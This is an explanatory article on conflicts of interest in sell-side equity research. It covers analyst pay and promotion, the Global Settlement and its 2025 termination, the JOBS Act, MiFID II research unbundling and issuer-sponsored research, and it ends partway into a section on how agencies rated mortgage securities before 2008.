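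In the main analysis, which covers 1994 to 2005, analysts who placed in *Institutional Investor*'s poll earned 61% more than otherwise similar colleagues. Some of that gap reflects lasting differences in ability, because when the same analyst gained or lost a place in the poll, pay changed by only 16%. Pay was also about 7% higher for each $1 million in share-underwriting fees that the bank earned from companies the analyst covered. Fees from bond issues and merger advice made no detectable difference to pay.

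Groysberg and colleagues tried several measures of the accuracy of earnings forecasts and found no link between any of them and pay. The bank didn't track accuracy, and its research director told them that a good analyst was one whose services clients used and paid for, whether or not the forecasts were right. Buy recommendations that returned 30% added only about 2% to the following year's pay, while appearing in the *Wall Street Journal*'s list of top stock pickers added 16%. Records from a second large bank for 1988 to 1993 gave similar results overall.

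The pay study did not test whether optimism raised pay. Analysts' bonuses may have been linked to underwriting fees because banks rewarded flattering research, or because analysts helped find companies that wanted to sell shares and helped present the offerings to investors. Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm found no evidence that flattering research won underwriting business, so bonuses tied to fees did not necessarily reward optimism.

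### Why the evidence on pay and job moves differs

Analysts' own accounts match the pay records. In a survey by Brown, Call and colleagues (2013), analysts rated industry knowledge as the most important influence on their pay and put accurate forecasts and profitable recommendations at the bottom. 82.7% said the client votes that guide trading commissions were very important to their careers, while 37.3% said the same of *Institutional Investor*'s rankings. One analyst said client votes determined a quarter of the bonus pool.

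Groysberg and colleagues try to reconcile the conflicting findings on accuracy by suggesting that banks ignore ordinary differences in accuracy but dismiss analysts who make very large errors. Analysts who left their first bank for a lower-status broker, or disappeared from the forecast data, had made larger errors than others covering the same companies. This explanation also fits the heavy penalties that Hong and Kubik found for the least accurate tenth, but it doesn't explain why the most accurate tenth moved up more often. Those analysts may have known their industries better, and other brokers may have hired them for that knowledge without checking their forecasts.

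The survey and the data on job moves conflict less about pessimism than they seem to. Analysts said the most likely consequences of a recommendation well below the consensus were more credibility with clients and less access to the company's managers. They thought lower pay and worse promotion prospects were much less likely. Hong and Kubik also found no significant penalty for the most pessimistic analysts. They did find a reward for the most optimistic analysts, but the survey question did not cover optimism.

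Access to managers still affects income indirectly, because clients pay brokers for meetings with managers. One analyst told Brown and colleagues that a company cancelled a planned series of investor meetings immediately after a downgrade. Another said that a company rated "sell" by a broker's analyst would not attend that broker's conferences.

### Forecasts about a possible employer

Analysts who cover banks have an unusual conflict of interest, because some of the companies they assess might later hire them. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017), in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, compared each analyst's forecasts for banks that had share-research departments with the same analyst's forecasts for financial companies that had none. The data cover forecasts from 1999 to 2006 by analysts who worked outside the top brokers and so had the most to gain from a move.

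These analysts' first forecasts of the year were relatively more optimistic for possible employers, and their last forecasts were relatively more pessimistic. Companies like this walk-down, and it was steeper for those that could offer the analyst a job. Analysts whose last forecasts for possible employers were more pessimistic were also more likely to move to a higher-status broker, but pessimism in their last forecasts for other companies was not linked to such moves. An analyst who sincerely admired a bank would have little reason to switch from relative optimism to relative pessimism just before its results.

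The pattern grew stronger after the Global Settlement of 2003, when banks were cutting research budgets and jobs. Underwriting pressure is an unlikely explanation for the increase, because the settlement was meant to reduce that pressure. But banks with research departments might have differed from the others in ways that affected forecasts. Horton and colleagues matched the two groups on characteristics such as size, risk and share turnover, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

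Analysts became less optimistic when their own employer sold shares to the public. *How Does Going Public Affect Employee Behavior?* (Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues, 2021) compared analysts at 23 brokers that went public with other analysts who covered the same companies in the same year. Around the listing, optimism in the brokers' forecasts fell by 0.068% of the share price, or about 3.4 cents on a $50 share. Recommendation changes also became less favourable.

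The change came mainly from analysts who stayed with the broker throughout, so hiring and firing do not explain it. Bradshaw and colleagues attribute it to closer scrutiny by investors, lawyers and the press. They found no such change in the years before or after the two-year period around the listing, so the scrutiny may have had only a temporary effect. An earlier study they cite found that Moody's ratings, by contrast, became more favourable after Moody's listed.

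### Investors and rivals as a restraint

The more large investors held big stakes in a company, the more they restrained analysts' recommendations, according to Ljungqvist and colleagues. Analysts also forecast earnings more accurately for companies owned mostly by institutions and reacted faster to bad news about them, usually by downgrading the share after its price fell steeply.

This restraint is weakest at companies owned mainly by individuals, where it is most needed. Institutions' votes can also encourage bias. A fund manager who values private meetings with executives will vote for an analyst who can arrange them, and that analyst has to stay on good terms with the company.

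Competition among analysts may limit exaggeration, because an inflated estimate is easier to notice when somebody else publishes a sober one. This effect is hard to test because analysts choose which companies to cover. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk dealt with this in 2010 by studying mergers between brokers. If both brokers cover the same company, the merged firm doesn't need two analysts on it and often dismisses one. The company then loses an analyst for reasons unrelated to its prospects.

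Hong and Kacperczyk compared such companies with others that the mergers had not affected. In the year after a merger, forecasts for the companies that had lost coverage became relatively more optimistic, and the effect was strongest where few analysts had covered the company to begin with. Losing one forecaster at random should leave the average unchanged if the rest carry on as before, so the result suggests that the remaining analysts became less restrained. (Competition among rating agencies worked differently, because an issuer can choose which agency to pay.)

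The Global Settlement also reduced the number of analysts, so weaker competition might have caused the stronger pattern that Horton and colleagues found after 2003. However, they found much the same pattern at companies that had not lost coverage.

### How promotion selects optimists

Hong and Kubik's results could arise even if every analyst published exactly what they believed. Some analysts may be naturally more hopeful than others, and if brokers prefer to hire the hopeful ones, optimists will gradually fill the best jobs. An optimistic forecast also needs a convincing report to support it, and that report may be easier to write for an analyst who believes the forecast.

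A rough calculation shows how far this could go. If analysts moved only between high-status and low-status brokers, and their chances stayed the same every year, then in the long run

share at high-status brokers = chance of moving up ÷ (chance of moving up + chance of moving down)

For the average experienced analyst, this gives 2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 7.8), or 26%, which is close to the actual 23%. Analysts in the most optimistic tenth had about a 5.2% chance of moving up and a 4.8% chance of moving down, so the same calculation gives 52%. If a tenth of all analysts were permanently that optimistic, they would end up with about 18% of the jobs at high-status brokers and 7% of those elsewhere.

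The true effect is probably smaller, because analysts stayed in Hong and Kubik's data for just over four years on average, which is too short for the sorting to finish. A high optimism score over three years also may not reflect a permanent trait. But analysts at the most prestigious brokers could still be more optimistic than the profession as a whole without anyone asking them to change a forecast. Banning banks from paying analysts out of banking revenue would not prevent this, because brokers could keep hiring optimists.

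## Did separating research from investment banking reduce the bias?

Separating research from investment banking reduced the bias at the twelve US banks that regulators punished in a settlement. Affiliation bias at those banks fell by as much as 81% and had disappeared by 2009. It persisted at other large banks, which were outside the settlement but had to follow similar industry rules. After Congress later let analysts take more part in some share offerings, their forecasts became more optimistic and less accurate. US regulators have nevertheless ended the special restrictions on the twelve banks and now rely on a rule for the whole industry.

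### The Merrill Lynch emails

In April 2002, after a ten-month investigation, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, published internal emails from the brokerage firm Merrill Lynch. According to CNN/Money's *Merrill ordered to reform ratings* (2002), an analyst had called the internet company InfoSpace a "piece of junk" on a day when Merrill gave the shares its top rating. The shares closed at $21 that day and had fallen to about $1.50 by the time Spitzer published the emails.

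Merrill replied that the emails showed a normal debate among analysts, and that it did not tie their pay directly to banking deals. In *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget* (2003), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described later evidence that is harder to explain as debate. On the day Merrill began to cover GoTo.com, an institutional client asked its internet analyst, Henry Blodget, what was interesting about the company apart from banking fees. Blodget answered "nothin", but other investors had only the published report. A junior analyst who worked on that report had written that small investors might lose their retirement savings "because we don't want [GoTo's CFO] to be mad at us".

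Blodget also resented the pressure, and in one email he threatened to start rating shares "like we see them, no matter what the ancillary business consequences are" unless managers explained how to treat sensitive banking clients. In 2003 he agreed to pay $4 million and accepted a permanent ban from the industry.

### What the settlement required

Ten banks, including Merrill, settled with regulators in April 2003 without admitting or denying the allegations, and two more followed in 2004. The first ten agreed to pay $1,387.5 million, according to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003). This included $487.5 million in penalties, $387.5 million in repaid profits, $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education. Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup, paid the most, $400 million.

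The Global Settlement also required the banks to put research and banking in physically separate departments with separate reporting lines. Bankers could no longer influence the research budget, which companies analysts covered or what analysts earned. Analysts could no longer help the bank pitch for business or join roadshows, the meetings at which a company presents its offering to investors. The two departments could communicate only in specified circumstances. If they discussed the merits of a possible deal, someone from the bank's legal or compliance department had to be present.

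For five years, each bank also had to buy research from at least three independent firms and offer it to customers. The banks had to publish their analysts' past ratings and price targets so investors could compare performance. Because analysts had a habit of dropping a company without publishing the bad news, Merrill had to issue a final report giving its reasons whenever it stopped covering one.

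Rules for the whole industry changed at about the same time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 called for rules on analysts' conflicts of interest, and the stock exchanges and the brokers' own regulator put those rules into effect. They also kept analysts out of pitches and stopped bankers from supervising them, but were looser on pay. According to *Conflict or Credibility* (Spindler, 2006), a broker could still link analysts' pay to its banking business in general if it disclosed the link in its reports, but not to a specific deal.

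### Twelve banks and the rest

The industry rules covered every broker, but the settlement covered only twelve banks, so comparing those banks with other brokers can help separate the effects of the rules and the settlement. Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) made this comparison in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, using recommendations from 1998 to 2009. They measured how far each recommendation was from the median recommendation for the same share.

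They counted analysts as affiliated if their bank had underwritten the company's shares or bonds, or had advised it on a merger. Most earlier studies had looked only at share underwriting. They then compared affiliated and unaffiliated analysts, before and after the settlement, at the twelve banks and elsewhere.

Before the settlement, affiliated analysts were clearly more favourable, both at the twelve banks and at the others. Afterwards, the gap at the twelve banks fell by up to 81%. A fall of that size from the 0.36 of a grade that Lin and McNichols found for lead underwriters' analysts would leave 0.07. At the other banks, affiliated analysts continued to give more favourable ratings and fewer unfavourable ones. The switch from five rating grades to three did not explain these results.

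The bias that remained at the twelve banks seems to have come from analysts who worked there before the settlement. Larocque, in a summary of the study, reports that the analysts who replaced them showed no affiliation bias, and that the bias had disappeared by the end of the period. At the other banks, both old and new analysts were biased. Larocque suggests that the twelve banks changed their culture, hiring or training. If hiring was responsible, it had the opposite effect to the promotion of optimists that Hong and Kubik's results suggest.

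Corwin and his co-authors think the punishment gave the twelve banks more reason to avoid biased research, and that the industry rules were "largely ineffective" at reducing bankers' influence at large banks outside the settlement. The first conclusion is harder to establish than the second. The twelve banks paid large penalties, received more bad publicity and had to build stricter barriers at about the same time. Comparing them with other banks shows the combined effect, but not how much each change contributed. Regulators also did not choose the twelve at random, and a bank caught when its research was most biased might have improved anyway.

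Kadan, Madureira, Wang and Zach (2009) give the industry rules more credit because they found that favourable ratings fell across the whole market. Comparing analysts with the median cannot detect a decline in optimism shared by all of them. The industry rules may therefore have reduced this shared optimism without narrowing the gap between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts, though falling share prices could have had the same effect.

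Kadan and colleagues also found that affiliated analysts were no longer more likely than others to issue favourable ratings, although they were still reluctant to issue unfavourable ones. This conflicts with the finding that affiliated analysts at banks outside the settlement went on issuing more favourable ratings, possibly because results for the whole market combine the twelve settlement banks, which did much of the underwriting, with the rest. A study of share offerings would also miss any effect of ties through bonds and mergers.

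The reforms also made recommendations less informative, and a 2012 study by Guan, Lu and Wong found that forecasts became less accurate. Analysts who can't talk to bankers face less pressure from them, but they also lose a source of information.

### Letting analysts back in

Congress reversed part of the separation in the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of April 2012. An industry task force had argued that the research rules discouraged coverage of small companies and favoured institutions, which had better access to analysts. The law applied to companies with less than $1 billion in annual revenue before their first share offering. Analysts at the banks underwriting these offerings could now attend pitch meetings, join the bankers' examination of the company and talk to investors before the offering at the bankers' request. They still couldn't join roadshows or promise favourable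 coverage, and banks couldn't tie analysts' pay to banking revenue.

This gave researchers a cleaner test than the early 2000s, when many rules changed at once. *The Consequences to Analyst Involvement in the IPO Process* (Dambra, Field and colleagues, 2018) studied companies that went public between January 2004 and June 2014. Its main tests used 506 companies that had both affiliated and unaffiliated coverage within 180 days of the offering, of which 411 were below the revenue limit and 95 above it. The study left out offerings from the first seven months after the law passed, when banks were unsure what it allowed.

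For each company, the study compared the median affiliated forecast of quarterly earnings with the median unaffiliated one. It then measured how much this gap changed after the law:

effect of the law = change in the gap at smaller companies − change in the gap at larger companies

The larger companies show what would probably have happened at the smaller ones without the law. If affiliated analysts' errors grew, relative to other analysts' errors, by 0.5% of the share price at smaller companies and by 0.1% at larger ones, the method would attribute the 0.4% difference to the law.

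The actual result was close to that. Affiliated analysts' relative accuracy worsened more at the smaller companies, by 0.42% of the share price, and their optimism grew by a similar amount. On a $20 share, that is about 8 cents for a single quarter. In one well-known case, though, greater access apparently made affiliated analysts more cautious. Before Twitter's offering, its underwriters' analysts forecast 2015 revenue about 28% below the average forecast of four unaffiliated analysts. But they gave that forecast to clients privately and had not published it.

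The finding is also surprising because Lin and McNichols found no affiliation bias in near-term earnings forecasts. They studied companies that were already listed, and analysts have more room to be optimistic about newly listed ones. Even so, the prospect of having a forecast checked against quarterly earnings within months does not always prevent optimism.

Investors partly adjusted for the bias. Share prices moved less when affiliated analysts began to cover the smaller companies, but investors who bought at that point still lost 3% to 4% by the next earnings announcement. Dambra and colleagues suggest that many of the buyers were individuals and many of the sellers institutions, though they infer this from other studies and did not observe who traded.

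After the law, optimistic research was also more closely linked to heavier trading and higher offer prices, which earn banks more money, and to larger first-day gains, which benefit the banks' institutional clients. These links don't prove that optimism caused the gains, because analysts may have become more optimistic about offerings that were already popular.

The study's main weakness is that it covers only 20 months after the law. Its broader sample contains 244 offerings from that period, only 37 of them by larger companies. The law also let smaller companies disclose less, which might have made their earnings harder to forecast, but that would affect both groups of analysts. The results also held when the study matched companies from before and after the law on size, profitability and other characteristics.

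### Could a conflict of interest be useful?

Spindler, a law professor, argues that banning these conflicts was a mistake because investors could learn something from them. A company about to sell shares may have good prospects that it is afraid to describe in the prospectus, where it is liable even for honest errors. Its underwriter learns about those prospects while preparing the offering. The underwriter's analyst can then publish a favourable opinion under a looser standard, with liability for fraud but not for honest mistakes.

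A bank's promise of favourable research is informative only if praising a bad company would cost the bank more than it earns. Suppose an offering brings in a $7 million fee, and favourable research on a bad company would eventually cost the bank $10 million in lawsuits and lost reputation. The bank will then promise favourable research only to companies it thinks are good, so investors can treat the promise as good news. If the cost is only $3 million, the bank will promise it to every company, and investors will learn nothing from the promise.

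Spindler describes two other benefits. A bank that has promised to praise a company's shares has more reason to work hard on the offering, because it will look foolish if the shares do badly. Banks that compete by promising research may also give companies a better deal in an industry where banks might otherwise avoid competing with each other.

The weakest assumption is that investors know about the conflict and discount it correctly. Spindler points out that the conflicts were public knowledge and that brokers disclosed them in their reports. Large investors did discount affiliated research, but Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that small investors took the ratings literally. The ratings might have done little to separate good companies from bad ones even if everyone had discounted them. Spindler cites an SEC study in which underwriters' analysts covered 308 of 317 newly listed companies,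 and their coverage was overwhelmingly positive.

The JOBS Act results also count against the theory, since more involvement in offerings led to less accurate forecasts and smaller price reactions. The test is incomplete because banks still could not trade favourable research for underwriting business, something they did in the market Spindler describes. Spindler prefers fuller disclosure of conflicts and heavier penalties for fraud to a ban. The case for penalties fits Corwin and his co-authors' view that punishment changed the twelve banks' behaviour.

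### The end of the settlement

The settlement allowed later rules to replace its requirements, and a court removed some of those requirements in March 2010. According to Posner, a lawyer at the firm Cooley, the court dropped the bans on bankers influencing analysts' pay and on analysts soliciting business, because industry rules already contained similar bans. It kept the requirements for physical separation and chaperones, and refused to let bankers ask analysts about market trends without a chaperone.

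In 2015 FINRA adopted Rule 2241, which covers share research at all brokers. The banks asked the court in June and December 2025 to end the settlement's remaining restrictions. The SEC agreed on 5 December, in *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), citing Rule 2241 and the settlement's provision for replacing its terms. The table compares the settlement's remaining terms with Rule 2241, using accounts by Posner, Cook of FINRA and the law firm Ropes & Gray.

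| Issue | Settlement after 2010 | Rule 2241 |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers' influence on analysts' pay | Left to industry rules | Ban |
| Analysts soliciting banking business | Left to industry rules | Ban |
| Bankers and analysts discussing a possible deal | Only with a chaperone | Each firm sets its own safeguards, with or without chaperones |
| Separation of departments | Physical separation | Information barriers or other safeguards |
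| Firms covered | The banks that settled | All brokers, with exemptions for those that do little banking |

The banks argued that the old restrictions blocked harmless contact. For example, a banker could not ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call, or listen silently to an analyst's call with a company's managers. SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda, in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), also blamed the restrictions for some of the decline in research on smaller companies. The American Securities Association, a trade group, called the decline "directly tied to the unintended consequences of this settlement" in *Revisiting SEC's Global Research Analyst Settlement Will Help Make IPOs Great Again* (2025). Neither statement gives evidence that separates the settlement's effect from other causes. Cook attributes the decline to "a variety of factors", and new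 European rules on paying for research also affected US brokers.

Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, criticised the decision in the *Wall Street Journal* that month under the headline "The SEC May Make Wall Street Analysts Corrupt Again". He was especially concerned about the loss of chaperones. Two SEC directors replied that keeping the settlement would favour "nostalgia over progress", as the lawyer Lofchie reports in *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement*. Lofchie wants to go further and also loosen the rules on analysts' pay and on bankers' influence over which companies analysts cover.

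The federal court in New York has since approved the change, according to Cook. FINRA met with brokers in January 2026 about its research rules and plans to "streamline" them.

### Does Rule 2241 replace the settlement?

Rule 2241 covers more than 250 firms that the settlement did not, and some of its requirements are broader. For example, brokers must manage every material conflict that affects research, not only those from banking. The law firm Simpson Thacher therefore says in *SEC Agrees to Terminate Remaining Undertakings Under the Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) that the practical effect of ending the settlement "may be limited".

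The research gives less reason for confidence in Rule 2241, which replaced one of the industry rules that Corwin and his co-authors found largely ineffective at banks outside the settlement. Their data end in 2009, six years before the new rule, so they can't show whether it works better. The new rule also did not tighten every restriction. Dambra and colleagues describe it as extending the JOBS Act's looser treatment of analysts to larger companies, and their results suggest that the contact this treatment allows increases bias even when the rules on pay stay the same.

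Cook defends the rule with a 2014 case in which analysts improperly solicited business from a company planning to go public. Some worked at banks in the settlement and others did not, and FINRA punished both groups under its own rules. Cook concludes that the settlement had prevented nothing. But the court had removed the settlement's ban on soliciting four years earlier, so the case mainly shows that an industry rule allowed punishment without preventing the misconduct.

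Cook also notes that regulators brought none of their later research cases under the settlement. That could mean the settlement was redundant, or that the banks obeyed it. The risk from ending it depends on why bias fell at the twelve banks. If bias fell because the banks feared more penalties, FINRA can maintain that fear by enforcing Rule 2241. If it fell because of the chaperones and stricter barriers, it could return as bankers and analysts begin to talk more freely. It would be less likely to return quickly if the banks have permanently changed whom they hire.

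Nobody can yet tell from the market which is right. Underwriters' analysts were uniformly positive about SpaceX, and buy ratings have been unusually common in 2026, but the rising market also affected analysts at banks outside the settlement. A better test would repeat Corwin and his co-authors' comparison using recommendations from 2026 onwards, and check whether affiliation bias grows at the former settlement banks but not at the others.

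## What changed when European investors had to pay for research separately?

After European Union rules made fund managers pay for research separately from trading in January 2018, the average European company lost 6% to 10% of the analysts covering it, and those who remained made more accurate forecasts. The change weakened analysts' motive to generate trades, but probably not their need to please company managers. The EU and the UK have since let fund managers combine the two payments again.

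### Research inside the commission

The American reforms of 2002 to 2004 dealt with investment banking and still let fund managers pay for research through trading commissions. Oxera's *Unbundling* (2019) contrasts these commissions, which come out of the fund's value, with the management fee, which investors can see.

Fund managers therefore had little reason to ask whether research was worth its price. *MiFID II research unbundling* (Amzallag, Guagliano and Lo Passo, 2021) cites an estimate that the 15 largest investment banks sent out more than 40,000 research notes a week and that clients opened fewer than 5% of them. A manager who chose a broker for its research might also accept a worse deal on the trades.

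Commissions also encouraged optimism. *The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms* (Fang, Hope and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2006 study by Cowen, Groysberg and Healy in which analysts at brokers that relied on trading revenue were more optimistic than analysts at firms that also did underwriting.

### One fund before and after

MiFID II, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, required brokers to price research and trading separately. Fund managers could pay for research out of their own revenue or charge clients through a special account with a budget agreed in advance. They also had to show that outside research improved their investment decisions. Otherwise it counted as an inducement, a benefit that might influence where they sent their trades.

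Suppose a fund holds €500 million, charges investors 0.75% a year and trades €400 million of shares. Its brokers charge 0.15% of each trade, although 0.05% would cover the trading alone.

| Yearly amount | Before 2018 | After, if the manager pays | After, if clients pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management fee | €3,750,000 | €3,750,000 | €3,750,000 |
| Trading commission | €600,000, research included | €200,000 | €200,000 |
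| Separate research charge to investors | None | None | €400,000 |
| Investors' total cost | €4,350,000 | €3,950,000 | €4,350,000 |
| Research bill paid by the manager | None | €250,000 | None |

In the middle column, the manager has cut the research budget from €400,000 to €250,000. That cut adds €150,000 to the manager's profit, whereas before 2018 it would have added nothing. If clients pay instead, they can see the €400,000 charge and ask what it paid for. Fang and colleagues report that most fund managers said they would pay for research themselves.

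Investors in the example save €400,000 when the manager pays for research, provided the management fee doesn't rise. Real investors may not have gained. A study of early Swedish data found neither lower costs nor better fund performance, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *MiFID II unbundling did not boost mutual fund investor returns*.

### Fewer analysts, better forecasts

Three studies compared European companies with North American ones, which the rules did not cover directly. Fang and colleagues used data from 2015 to February 2019. Guo and Mota (2021) compared the EU with the United States in *Should information be sold separately?* They give figures for 2014 to 2018 in IR Impact's *How Mifid II has increased competition and improved research quality*, written before the final version of their paper. Lang, Pinto and Sul (2019) used quarterly forecasts from 2015 to 2018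 in *MiFID II unbundling and sell side analyst research* and left out the UK.

| Study | Analysts per European company | Companies that lost most | Forecast accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Down 6% | Smaller companies | Better |
| Guo and Mota | Down 8% | Large companies | Better, with errors down 18% |
| Lang and colleagues | Down about 10% | Medium-sized and large companies | Better |

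The 6% fall is less than half an analyst per company, from an earlier average of 7.2. The 10% fall is even smaller in absolute terms, because the average European company in that study had only 1.8 analysts making quarterly forecasts.

Average accuracy could have improved just because bad forecasters left. To rule this out, Fang and colleagues compared each analyst's forecasts for the same company before and after the change, and still found smaller errors afterward. They also found that share prices reacted more to recommendations, but this result was not significant when they matched European companies with similar North American ones.

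Another possible explanation is that American profits became harder to forecast. The United States cut its corporate tax rate at almost the same time, which could have made European analysts look better by comparison. But Fang and colleagues found that errors also fell when they looked at Europe alone. That fall may reflect an earlier trend, though, because Amzallag and colleagues found signs that European forecasts had been improving since about 2012. The improvement is probably real, since three studies with different samples agree on it, but its size is uncertain.

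Losing analysts also makes a consensus less reliable, because individual errors partly cancel out in an average. If analysts' errors are independent and centred on zero,

consensus error = one analyst's typical error ÷ √(number of analysts)

Suppose analysts' errors are independent. If a company loses 8% of the analysts covering it and the rest reduce their errors by 18%, the consensus error falls by about 15%. But if it goes from two analysts to one, and that one improves by 18%, the error rises by 16%. Real analysts share many of their errors, so losing one matters less than this, but the loss can still worsen the consensus most at companies with few analysts.

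Lang and colleagues found that investors overall learned less from analysts. Share prices reacted more to each forecast, but analysts made fewer of them, and more of the news about profits came out only when companies reported their results. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened, which makes trading more expensive.

The studies differ on which analysts left. Guo and Mota found that less accurate analysts were more likely to drop out, and Fang and colleagues' 2019 draft found that analysts who dropped coverage had been less accurate and more optimistic. But Lang and colleagues found in the 2023 version of their paper that the more accurate, experienced and senior analysts were more likely to leave, often for jobs with fund managers. Both findings could be true if brokers dismissed their weakest analysts while fund managers hired the best. Fang and colleagues found some evidence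 that European fund managers employed more analysts of their own, whose forecasts may be excellent but are not public.

### Less pressure from trading, more from managers

*MiFID II and the unbundling of analyst research from trading execution* (Lourie, Shanthikumar and Yoo, 2023) tested the trading motive by comparing each broker's share of the trading in a stock with its analysts' forecasts of the company's profits. After the rules took effect, optimism was less closely linked to that share. European analysts also became less likely than American ones to remain optimistic about the stocks that mattered most to their broker's trading business. The link between trading and accuracy weakened too, as one would expect once clients could pay for good research directly.

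Analysts did not necessarily become less optimistic overall. In their 2019 draft, Lang and colleagues found that, relative to American analysts, European analysts issued more buy and strong buy recommendations, with no significant increase in sells, but revised their earnings forecasts down more often and up less often. Company managers prefer this combination of favorable recommendations and lower forecasts. A weaker economy might explain the lower forecasts, but it should not have produced more buys.

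Lang and colleagues suggest that analysts needed managers' help more after unbundling, because clients who pay separately for research want information they can't get elsewhere. If so, unbundling reduced one pressure towards optimism but increased another. The evidence is indirect, and the abstract of the 2023 version does not mention the result.

*The Effects of MiFID II on Voluntary Disclosure* found that EU companies also issued more guidance about their own earnings after the change, especially if they had lost research coverage. The guidance was more thorough than before and offset some of the harm to trading in their shares. But it made investors more dependent on the companies' own estimates, which managers can use to lower expectations.

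### Did small companies lose out?

Large companies lost more analysts than small ones but still had many left. Amzallag and colleagues cite work by Anselmi and Petrella in which the largest companies lost 1.55 analysts from an average of 18 to 20, while small ones lost 0.22 from an average of four or five. The largest companies also lost a greater share of their analysts, but a company with only one analyst can lose all its coverage.

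Fang and colleagues found that 238 of the 3,142 European companies with an analyst in 2017 had none in 2018. Among companies with few institutional shareholders, 13.8% lost all coverage after the change, compared with 4.2% of the rest. The North American figures were 1.5% and 0.2%. Individuals probably own a larger share of the companies that institutions avoid, and these individuals have fewer other sources of research than institutions do.

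The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's market regulator, examined 8,000 listed companies in *MiFID II research unbundling* (2020) and found no material evidence of harm. A later working paper by Amzallag and colleagues at ESMA compared 2,605 small and medium-sized companies with 3,122 larger ones. It found that, relative to the larger companies, the smaller ones did not lose more research, become more likely to lose all coverage, or get worse forecasts. About 270 companies lost all coverage in 2019, up from 140 in 2017, but the number had been rising since 2012. Until around the end of 2018, more companies gained coverage than lost it.

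A comparison between small and large European companies can't detect a loss that both groups suffered. The working paper also reports that the median company had three analysts both before and after the change, but that calculation includes only companies that had coverage throughout 2006 to 2019, so it leaves out every company that lost all its analysts.

Andrew Bailey, then head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, also called the evidence on smaller companies inconclusive, according to Markets Media's *MiFID II increases research unbundling in US*. He was more concerned that very low prices for written research might drive out competitors. A bank that sells research below cost is still subsidising it from its other business, so separate pricing does not guarantee that research pays for itself.

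### The return of joint payments

The EU began to relax the separate-payment rule in 2021, when it exempted research on companies whose market value had stayed below €1 billion for three years. Research still continued to decline, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026). Unbundling may not be the main cause of that longer decline. Amzallag and colleagues also point to the growth of index funds, which hold every share in an index and need little research.

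The UK, which had left the EU, went further. A government-commissioned review recommended in July 2023 that fund managers again be allowed to pay for research and trading together. The Financial Conduct Authority allowed these joint payments from August 2024, on conditions that include setting a research budget. The EU has made a similar change to MiFID II through its Listing Act, a package of laws meant to make stock markets more attractive to companies. The change applied from 6 June 2026.

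Joint payments may bring back some coverage because they let managers pass the cost to investors again. The manager in the earlier example could cover the €250,000 research bill through commissions instead of paying it directly. But the manager would then have less reason to be selective, and Guo and Mota attribute the improvement in forecasts to that selectiveness. Budgets and disclosure might keep managers somewhat selective.

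### Companies that pay for their own coverage

A company that analysts ignore can pay for research on itself. This issuer-sponsored research applies the issuer-pays model of credit ratings to stocks. French industry bodies drew up a charter for it in 2022, but the Commission says the practice has not developed across the EU because it has not been considered objective enough. The Commission cites this perception without giving a measure of how biased the research is.

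The EU's code of conduct for issuer-sponsored research largely follows the French charter, according to AMAFI's *Financial analysis*. The code took effect on 7 September 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing MiFID II* (2026) reports. Only research that complies with the code may be labelled "issuer-sponsored research". Any other research that a company pays for counts as a marketing communication, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA final draft RTS establishing EU code of conduct for issuer-sponsored research*.

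Providers must manage conflicts of interest as other research firms do. They must also give the investment firms that distribute their research details of the contract, their pay and the share of their revenue that the research generates. If the company pays the whole cost, the research must be available to all investors, which could help individual investors who have lost other public coverage. Linklaters' *MiFID II Commission adopts delegated regulation establishing an EU code of conduct* says that a company may not end a contract early because it dislikes the report or the recommendation.

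That protection is valuable but limited, because a company can still choose a provider known for favourable reports and decline to renew the contract of one that disappoints it. The check on compliance has a similar weakness, because the investment firms that distribute the research are still responsible for ensuring it follows the code, but they may take into account the opinion of an independent third party that the research provider appoints.

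## How did rating agencies calculate ratings for mortgage securities before 2008?

Rating agencies estimated how much a pool of mortgages could lose in a very bad outcome, and gave their top grade to the part of the pool that those losses would not reach. The estimate depended on how often borrowers would default, how likely they were to default together, and how much lenders would recover from the houses. Modest errors in these inputs did limited damage to the safest mortgage securities, but could wipe out top-rated bonds built from riskier mortgage securities.

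Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds paid from the repayments on a pool of mortgages. It gave its top grade, Aaa, to 90% of them by value, according to the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

### Two bonds and two tranches

Suppose an issuer puts two bonds in a pool. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. The issuer then sells two new $1 securities, called tranches, which absorb the pool's losses in a fixed order. The junior tranche pays nothing if either bond defaults, while the senior tranche pays nothing only if both do.

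If the two defaults are independent, the chance of both is 10% × 10%, or 1%. Half the money in the pool is now in a security ten times safer than either bond. If the bonds tend to default together, the senior tranche is riskier. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, measure this tendency with the default correlation, which is 0 for independent bonds and 1 for bonds that always default together. For two bonds that each default with probability p,

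chance that both default = p² + default correlation × p × (1 − p)

At a correlation of 0.2, this gives 1% + 0.2 × 9%, or 2.8%.

| Default correlation | Senior tranche's chance of default | Junior tranche's chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two chances add up to 20% in every row because correlation doesn't change the bonds' total risk. A higher correlation moves risk from the junior tranche to the senior one. An agency therefore has to estimate correlation to rate a senior tranche, which it doesn't have to do when rating a single company's bond.

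Larger pools make more of the money look safe. With three independent bonds and three tranches, the tranches' chances of default are 27.1%, 2.8% and 0.1%, so two-thirds of the money is in tranches safer than the individual bonds.

### A pool of thousands

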